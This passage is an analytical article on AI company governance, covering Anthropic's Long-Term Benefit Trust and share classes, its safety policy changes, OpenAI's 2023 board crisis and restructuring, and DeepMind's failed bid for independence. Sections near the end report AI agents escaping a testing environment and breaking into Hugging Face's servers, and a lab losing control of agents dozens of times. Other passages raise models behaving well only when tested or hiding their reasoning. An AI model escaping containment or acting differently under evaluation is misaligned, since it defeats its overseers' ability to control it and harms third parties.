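Anthropic's main argument for insulating directors from shareholders is the same one it gave for the trust, that shareholders may punish directors for responsible decisions that cost money. NDTV Profit reported that the company warned investors its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. Anthropic has also long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands, and its structure makes an unwanted takeover harder. This concern is serious because a hostile buyer would acquire Anthropic's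 models and the power to change their safeguards.

But the trust already provides much of this protection. Without Class F, public shareholders could elect only three of the seven directors, and Delaware law ordinarily requires the board to approve a merger. Class F goes further by giving the founders those three seats and letting them defeat any shareholder proposal. The case for Class F therefore has to depend on the founders themselves, whom Anthropic describes as particularly well suited to looking after its mission.

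A better argument for Class F is that trustees can be wrong too. If the directors they elected agreed to sell the company to a reckless buyer, the founders could vote the sale down. The trust's directors could also refuse to propose a merger that the founders wanted. It makes sense to require both groups to agree to a decision that is very hard to reverse.

Investors have objected to unequal voting rights for years without much success. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

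These returns help explain why investors keep buying such shares, but they don't show that founder control improves company performance. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more control because investors are eager to buy. The figures also measure only shareholders' gains, so they don't show whether founders with secure control treat the public well.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because the company is a public benefit corporation. The listing still went well. Anthropic sold shares at $83, and they closed at $88.91 on their second day. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private sale. Investors may have paid less than they would have for an ordinary company, but they were willing to buy without getting control.

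In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and fellow legal scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed Anthropic's structure as an experiment in corporate governance. Tallarita had argued after OpenAI's crisis that executives need restraining as well as investors, but Anthropic's structure restrains investors much more. Investors have almost no power over the founders, and the trust can restrain the founders only while its directors stay united and, if Mowshowitz is right, employees do not side with the founders.

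Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that it spreads power more widely than some of its competitors. The Straits Times contrasted its seven founders with SpaceX, which Elon Musk alone controls. If one founder became reckless, the others could outvote them. But the seven left OpenAI together in 2020, and some have known one another for more than a decade, so they may be too close and too like-minded to restrain one another. Protos objected that as few as four people could control the vote and that the public would have to take their fitness on faith.

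Popular AI, a newsletter about AI that people can run on their own computers, raised a similar concern on behalf of Claude's users. A small group's judgements about safety and acceptable uses could shape the product for years, and neither buying shares nor subscribing would give users much say. Anthropic could have answered part of this objection with a time limit, for example by letting the other Class A shareholders decide every ten years whether to renew the founders' majority, while the trust continued to protect the company from a takeover. Instead, the founders can keep their majority for as long as three of them stay.

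## What has the trust done with its powers?

Between May 2024 and April 2026, the trust appointed four people to Anthropic's board. There is no public record of it removing a director, and its trustees advise the company only in private.

### Four appointments

The table matches directors to the trust's seats in the order they joined the board. The trust gained its fourth seat when the board grew from five members to seven.

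| Director | Known for | Seat available from | Appointed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founding and running the data company Confluent | 2023 | May 2024 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founding Netflix | July 2024 | May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Serving in the Trump White House | November 2024 | February 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Running the drug company Novartis | Date not public | April 2026 |

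Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's appointees a majority. It did not name the appointees, but the fourth is almost certainly Liddell, because the other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

The trust got its majority about 17 months after becoming entitled to one in November 2024. When Liddell joined, Anthropic listed five existing directors: the Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. If the board still had only five seats then, the trustees could have taken their majority earlier by replacing Razavi or one of the Amodeis. Instead the board grew, and all three kept their seats.

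A careful search takes time, and the trustees may have seen no reason to hurry. But in those 17 months Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without the detailed evaluations it had once promised and rewrote its main safety policy. The trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on either decision. The majority may also have been brief, since by loops' count one of the four seats was empty again in early October.

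None of the four directors comes from AI safety research. Daniela Amodei argued for Narasimhan on the grounds that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant because a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug. It should help a director recognize when to ask for more evidence, but it may not help them tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning.

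The trust's control over its board seats weakened before the listing. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that a board committee controlled by the founders can now help overrule one of the trust's four appointments, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*. He thought this and other changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing the company's governance.

It is unclear whether the trustees consented or whether stockholders used the failsafe, which let a large enough majority of stockholders act without the trustees. If the trustees consented, they gave up some power just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, perhaps in exchange for protections elsewhere in the new structure. If they did not, stockholders have already overruled them once.

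### Who has served as a trustee

Nine people have served on the trust.

| Trustee | Field | Served | Reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | Since 2023 | – |
| Jason Matheny | National security and technology policy | 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 to spring 2024 | To join the US government's AI Safety Institute |
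| Kanika Bahl | Global development | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Philanthropy | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law | January to August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | Since July 2026 | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | Since October 2026 | – |

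The trust has not filled all five of its places since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three members for more than a year after Christiano's departure and again for the first half of 2026. If trustees decide by majority, two people could have chosen the director whose appointment gave the trust control of the board. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one place was still vacant after Stubbs joined.

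Anthropic picked the first trustees for their knowledge of AI safety, national security and social enterprise, according to TIME. Christiano was the only one who worked mainly on technical AI safety, and the trust has not replaced him with another such researcher. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. These backgrounds give some support to Mowshowitz's view that the trust is a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

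The change has advantages, though. TheWrap noted in 2023 that Anthropic's leaders were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that at least two trustees also had ties to it. A former central banker probably depends less on the founders' approval than someone from their own circle would. Stubbs has spent his career testing surprising claims against data. Still, the trust has a vacant seat, and because its purpose includes guarding against catastrophe, it ought to have at least one member who has studied how AI systems fail.

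### The trustee who joined management

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. In August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, responsible for its relations with governments. According to Business Standard, he was leaving the trust to take the job and would report to Daniela Amodei.

He had been a trustee for just over six months. For most of that time he was one of only three trustees, so he had a large say in the appointments of Narasimhan and Bernanke. He then went to work for the executives whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee.

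There is no public evidence that he did the company any favours as a trustee. When he joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) said he planned to return to Stanford that summer to lead two academic programmes, so he probably did not see the trust as a route to an executive job. He was also well qualified for the new post, having co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to report on safety standards and incidents. He rightly gave up his place on the trust.

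The period before he left raises a harder question, because a trustee who is discussing a job with a company has a reason not to annoy its executives. Neither he nor Anthropic has publicly said when those discussions began, or whether he stepped back from the trust's business during them. The ban on trustees holding a financial stake does little to prevent this conflict, because a trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a well-paid job. The remaining trustees also now know that Anthropic is willing to hire a trustee.

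Anthropic's published descriptions of the trust do not mention a waiting period before a trustee can join the company. The unpublished trust agreement might include one, but if so, either the agreement allowed this move or someone waived the waiting period. Anthropic has published more detailed conditions for the outside experts who review its safety reports. These reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, or any family, romantic or household ties to its staff, and their organisations should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Even these conditions do not stop a reviewer from taking a job at Anthropic later.

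Matheny set a stricter standard when he resigned over conflicts that had not yet arisen. A one-year waiting period and a duty to tell the other trustees as soon as job talks begin would deal with most of the problem and protect trustees such as Cuéllar from suspicions they can't easily disprove.

### The trust's part in the safety policy

The trust also has a role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said when it introduced the policy in 2023 that the board would have to consult the trust before approving changes, but the board did not need the trust's consent.

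The biggest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, though they let it relax its safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones. The new version dropped the pause, and Anthropic argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund disliked this change at first but came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The trustees' advice on the change is not public.

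Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months and explains why it is going ahead with them. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust more influence over how outsiders review these reports. The table shows the trust's role under the version in force since July, as set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

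| The trust's role | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Receives information | Risk Reports, after executives have approved them; the company's safety roadmap; regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards |
| Gives advice | Changes to the policy, which the board approves |
| Can demand | An outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private |
| Must give approval | The choice of outside reviewers; any Risk Report in which "marginal risk" plays a major part in the decision to go ahead |

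A marginal risk argument is the claim that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose so much. A developer in a race could use this argument to justify almost anything, so requiring approval from people outside management makes sense.

But the policy leaves judgement calls about its own interpretation, such as when the argument plays a major part, to the responsible scaling officer, a member of Anthropic's staff who also approves the reports. The trustees approve reports, not releases, so a model can come out between reports with only a separate risk analysis, which does not need their approval. In other cases the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the decision and then inform the trust and the board.

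The right to demand an outside review may be more useful, because it lets trustees draw on technical expertise they lack. Reviewers would see almost the whole report, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. They could criticise the company as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. However, the trustees would first have to judge whether the reviewers understood how safety tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. An AI safety researcher on the trust would be especially helpful in making that judgment.

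These powers are less secure than the trust's right to elect directors. Anthropic can remove them by changing the policy, and to do so the board must consult the trustees but does not need their consent. If the trustees objected, they would have to rely on their elected directors to vote against the change. Under the policy, regular updates about suspected breaches also go to the board and not the trust, so the trustees depend on directors or management to tell them about problems.

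### Why a quiet record is hard to read

The trustees are not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management, rejected a Risk Report or demanded an outside review. This could be because they agreed with the company, changed its plans in private or were too weak to resist.

Agreement is plausible because Anthropic chose the first trustees and still has a say in who joins them. When they left, Bahl and Robinson both praised the leadership's commitment to safety in the company's own announcement. A departing trustee would not usually complain there, but neither has publicly contradicted the praise.

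Private influence would also be hard to detect. Trustees who persuaded executives to delay a model would have no reason to embarrass them by making it public, especially after a public fight at OpenAI ended with its chief executive back in charge. The trustees may have gained their new powers of April 2026 by asking for them privately, but management may equally have offered them to make up for dropping the pause.

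The slow appointments and the changes before the listing are more consistent with a weak trust than a strong one, though they don't prove that the trust is weak. There is no sign that stockholders minded any of the trust's four appointments, so the appointments don't settle the doubt Stein-Perlman raised in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

Anthropic's descriptions of the trust have varied. In the company's June 2025 announcement, Fontaine called the trust a mechanism to help the company's leaders navigate critical decisions. A year later Anthropic described it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trust could fill the first role by giving advice that the company is free to reject, but to be a check it must be able to stop something.

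An invented example shows how little the lack of public disputes tells us. Suppose someone thinks the three explanations are equally likely. They put the chance of three years without a public dispute at 90% if the trustees agreed with management, 80% if they had private influence and 95% if they were weak. After three such years, the probabilities would be 34%, 30% and 36%, all close to the one third each started at.

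More specific disclosures would help much more:

- *Advice:* how often trustees asked management to change a plan, and how often it did. Frequent requests that succeeded would point to influence, and frequent refusals with no response from the trust would point to weakness.
- *Information:* what trustees asked to see and what the company withheld. If they made few requests for changes, this would help show whether they agreed with management or knew too little to object.
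- *Appointments:* whether the trust ever chose a director or trustee whom management opposed, and why its seats stayed empty for so long.
- *Safety reports:* which reports needed the trust's approval, how each trustee voted and whether they asked for an outside review.

Anthropic or the trust could publish most of this after a year's delay, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They could say immediately whether the trustees agreed to the changes before the listing, since the answer would reveal nothing about any model.

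## What happened when OpenAI and DeepMind tried to put control outside the owners' hands?

Anthropic's trustees have never fought the company's management in public, but OpenAI's board did in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking Google for an independent governing body and never got one.

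### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donations could not pay for the computing power the laboratory needed, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake.

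The subsidiary capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which would therefore get most of the gain if AI made OpenAI richer than any company in history.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Its directors owed their legal duty to the mission, and investors elected none of them. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Most directors had to be independent, meaning they held no stake in the company. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence to the company's technology did not cover AGI. By 2023 Microsoft had reportedly committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat.

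On paper, these directors had more power than Anthropic's trustees. They could dismiss the chief executive themselves, and investors had no failsafe for overruling them. But the nonprofit had become very small, with yearly expenses falling from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Its directors relied on the company they oversaw for staff and information.

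### Five days in November 2023

By then the board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so Sutskever and the three outsiders were a majority.

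At noon on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman on a video call. It also removed Brockman as chairman. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening. One of the researchers, Jakub Pachocki, is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

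On Saturday investors pressed the board to change its mind. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with wrongdoing or the company's finances, safety or security, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Over the weekend the board also approached Anthropic about a merger, with Dario Amodei as a possible replacement for Altman, but Amodei declined.

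Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati wanted him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They also complained that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in removing Altman.

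Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

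The law firm WilmerHale finished that investigation in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary, according to which the directors had not exceeded their authority but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board the same month. By then, Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

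### Why the directors gave way

The OpenAI board's legal power to dismiss Altman worked. The dismissal took effect, and no court ordered the directors to reverse it. They reinstated him because they faced losing almost everyone who could carry out OpenAI's mission.

Poor communication explains why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman better than it explains why he was reinstated. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from Murati. But the directors had not made sure that Murati would stand by the decision, and within two days she was working to reverse it. Anthropic's trustees could easily make the same mistake, because they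 are a step further from the company than OpenAI's directors were and would have to secure a successor without alerting the person they meant to remove.

Employees also had money at stake in the coming share sale. Since both loyalty to Altman and money gave them reason to sign the letter, we can't tell from it which mattered more. Anthropic's employees would face the same pressure, though perhaps in a milder form. OpenAI's staff risked losing a rare chance to sell, while Anthropic's shares trade every day, so a crisis would lower the value of employees' shares but they could still sell them.

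Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff probably mattered most. Seven hundred employees threatening to resign would ordinarily have had to find new jobs one by one, and some would have changed their minds. Microsoft could take them all at once, already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and had a licence to much of its technology. The directors could not count on the employees staying, because leaving would have changed little for most of them except their employer. A trust is less exposed to this danger if its company has several suppliers, as Anthropic does, but one of Anthropic's suppliers, Google, also competes for the same researchers.

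The directors could have weakened all of these pressures by explaining the dismissal. Lightcap had ruled out the reasons most likely to win sympathy, and Shear said he had checked that the dismissal was not over a specific disagreement about safety. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Toner's fuller account came six months later, too late to affect the outcome. Anthropic's trustees would start with the same disadvantage, but they could agree in advance who would speak for them and how much they could disclose.

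### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not change its structure within two years. That December it published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares and spend the proceeds on causes such as health, education and science, but would no longer control the business.

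The nonprofit's own board was considering this plan. It argued that investors who could provide enough money wanted ordinary shares, and that a richer charity could do more good. Both claims may have been true, but the directors were proposing to give up power that they had a duty to use for the nonprofit's mission. No investor, employee or member of the public had a vote that could stop them.

Opposition came from several sources. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which the board refused. In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Former employees and academics sent an open letter under the name Not For Private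 Gain.

OpenAI responded by appointing a commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, to advise on its philanthropy. Fortune (2025) suggested that OpenAI chose the timing and the famous members only partly for the sake of charity, and also because it needed support for its plan.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still told Bonta that the petition rested on serious misconceptions. The petitioners probably helped by drawing attention to the issue, but the two attorneys general could go to court. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials have an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI's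 announcement also mentioned its talks with the two attorneys general.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation can get more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

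OpenAI removed its caps on investors' returns. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps, so it would have done best if OpenAI became extremely profitable. Now it shares each extra dollar with the other owners. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI is verified to have reached AGI, whichever comes first.

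Jennings and Bonta let the deal proceed on conditions, which appear in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important ones concern safety:

- on safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests;
- the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions;
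- the committee can halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds;
- the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

OpenAI set up this committee in May 2024 with Altman as one of its original members (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to review safety decisions that he was responsible for making. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer and became chair in September, when Altman left the committee.

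The conditions on ownership and control are weaker than they look. Both documents call the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors "sole", but they don't use that word for its power to remove them, so someone else could share that power. The Foundation's board may also give up the Foundation's controlling shares. The Foundation must warn Bonta's office 21 days before agreeing to a change that would remove its right to appoint directors. The office could then go to court, but the memorandum does not give it a veto.

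Critics disagreed about how much control the Foundation had kept. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. This evidence does not fully support his conclusion, because the nonprofit's directors did try to impose their judgement in November 2023, though they failed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) still found the deal contrary to the charity's mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

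A year on, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked each condition against the public record. The table combines its findings with later events.

| The Foundation's formal power | Evidence of its use |
| --- | --- |
| Appoint the company's directors | Two new directors in July 2026 |
| Remove the company's directors | None public |
| Delay or halt a model | Two formal requests for delay, at undisclosed dates |
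| Approve changes to the company's mission, share classes or governance guidelines | None public |
| Obtain staff and technology from the company free of charge | No known staff dedicated to overseeing the company, as of September 2026 |

The two delays are better evidence than anything known about Anthropic's trust. Kolter described them under oath, and said that requests for more information had held up other models and that nobody had resisted. Without the models' names, it is hard to tell whether the committee prevented something dangerous or asked for a few more days of testing that the company had half expected to do anyway.

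### Two boards with mostly the same members

For the first ten months after the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. A director on both boards must ignore shareholders when deciding whether a model is safe, but consider them when deciding how to price it. The memorandum requires yearly training on these divided duties, taught partly by the company's chief compliance officer.

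The overlap keeps the directors better informed than outsiders would be, because they attend the company's meetings. But it removes much of the point of a separate controller, since the directors would mostly be overruling themselves. Anthropic keeps its trustees off its board, so they are more independent but less well informed.

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, to both boards. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) linked the choice to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men's companies are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website. Their experience would be useful in a listing, but their appointments do nothing to separate the two boards.

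Two months later the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, once led alignment research at OpenAI. The Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he does not face the same divided duties.

Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy Delaware, which wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, two directors who don't sit on the company's board. California, in slightly different wording, asks for a second "current" director who serves only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone already on the board when the parties signed, Christiano would not count, though he is plainly the kind of director the condition was meant to add.

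*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano did not intend his joining as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. It is sensible to judge his own committee by the same standard.

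### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business. OpenAI replied that he had known about its for-profit plans and supported them, and that he now ran a competitor. Musk asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026).

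Musk's case reached trial in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that she saw substantial evidence for the finding and had been ready to dismiss the case immediately.

To be in time, Musk needed to show harm after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury answered only these questions about dates, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) noted, and never reached the claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. (An appeal that his company xAI had under way by July concerns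 trade secrets in a separate case.)

OpenAI therefore won without being cleared of wrongdoing. The trial put some of its directors under oath, which is how outsiders learned about the safety committee's two delays. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. In fairness, he was answering a question about whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, but he didn't mention its most important power, which is to overrule the company on safety.

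In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion in grants over the following year, compared with $7.6 million in 2024. By September its stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $200 billion, so the promised minimum was about 0.5% of its wealth. By then it had hired people to run its work on health and on AI's risks to society, but had no chief executive.

### A test of the safety committee

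In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers after escaping a testing environment. Not For Private Gain's chronology shows that OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the tests. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that they did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

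The committee's power to halt releases did not help, because these models had not been released. Its authority also covers safety during development, so it could have demanded stricter containment if it had known about the warnings. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and an engineer deciding on a Saturday whether to restart a test is unlikely to think of asking them. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

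On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its monitoring and obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

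Bonta is suing both OpenAI and the Foundation, which he had relied on a year earlier to keep the company safe. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit uses California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally, so Bonta could have brought it against a developer with no nonprofit above it.

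### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three had pushed for OpenAI to preserve its ability to read models' reasoning.

OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Their statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), does not specify the breach.

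The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that a manager had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and had given him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Balesni thought OpenAI was implying he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that he believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

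OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A week before the dismissals, security staff asked to look at the employees' personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages.

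That discovery fits both accounts, because someone might want messages to disappear either to hide a leak or to avoid punishment for speaking frankly. The designs of unreleased models are also worth protecting, and Anthropic doesn't let its staff share them with METR. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but outsiders can't tell whether a breach was real or a pretext without seeing the evidence.

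The researchers addressed a letter to the board's safety committee and others. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable, let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts and set clear rules for working with outside organisations. The company's research leaders said they agreed with the main requests. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only actions that required sacrifice could repair the damage.

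OpenAI took one such action on 16 November, the day of Bonta's lawsuit, when it began embedded assessments by METR and three other organisations. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Starting the assessments is good evidence against the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal to shut METR out, but it doesn't reassure employees who wonder what they can safely say to METR.

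The committee could do more about that than anyone else, and it has a strong reason to, because it depends on employees for warnings and needs to know what happens to those who give them. Two of its members, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the company's board, and they have the expertise to judge whether the shared information was sensitive. They could examine the evidence in confidence and publish a one-line conclusion about whether the dismissals were justified.

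### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to secure outside control after selling the company. When Google bought it in 2014, they obtained a promise of an AI ethics board. Google never disclosed the members, and the board reportedly met only once.

DeepMind's founders then spent several years negotiating for more autonomy from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like the ones nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring.

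DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned all of DeepMind, paid for its research, and in 2019 wrote off about £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. It had no financial reason to give up any control, and the founders could offer only to stay. They could have threatened to leave with their staff, as OpenAI's employees later did, but most of those people would have needed another company with Google's computing power. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit had its powers before Microsoft invested, and Anthropic's founders wrote their governance plan into their first large funding round.

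A smaller experiment at DeepMind ended similarly. In 2016 its health division appointed a panel of independent reviewers, who could examine its work with British hospitals and published critical annual reports. The panel ended after Google absorbed the division. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders who had sought independence, now runs the combined laboratory and answers to Alphabet's chief executive.

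## How have trusts and foundations fared as controllers of companies outside AI?

Google refused to give DeepMind an independent governing body, but owners outside AI have often given such bodies control of their companies. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled the Danish brewer since 1882. Companies controlled this way have generally lasted well and earned ordinary or better profits. There is much less evidence that the controlling bodies can make a company give up profit to benefit people outside it, which Anthropic's trustees might have to do.

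### Denmark's foundation-owned companies

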